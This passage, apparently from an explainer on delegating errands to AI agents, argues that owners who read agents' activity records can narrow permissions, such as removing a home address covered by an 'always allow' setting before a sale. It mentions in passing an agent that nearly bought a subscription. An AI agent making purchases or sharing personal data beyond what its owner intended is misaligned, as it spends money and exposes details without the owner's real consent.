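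Records can also improve later decisions. An owner who learns that the agent nearly bought a subscription can stop delegating that kind of task or narrow a standing permission. This works only if the owner reads the records of errands that seemed to go well, which takes time. A clear record of the keyboard sale could have shown Robb that his "always allow" setting covered his home address, and he could have removed the address before the next sale.
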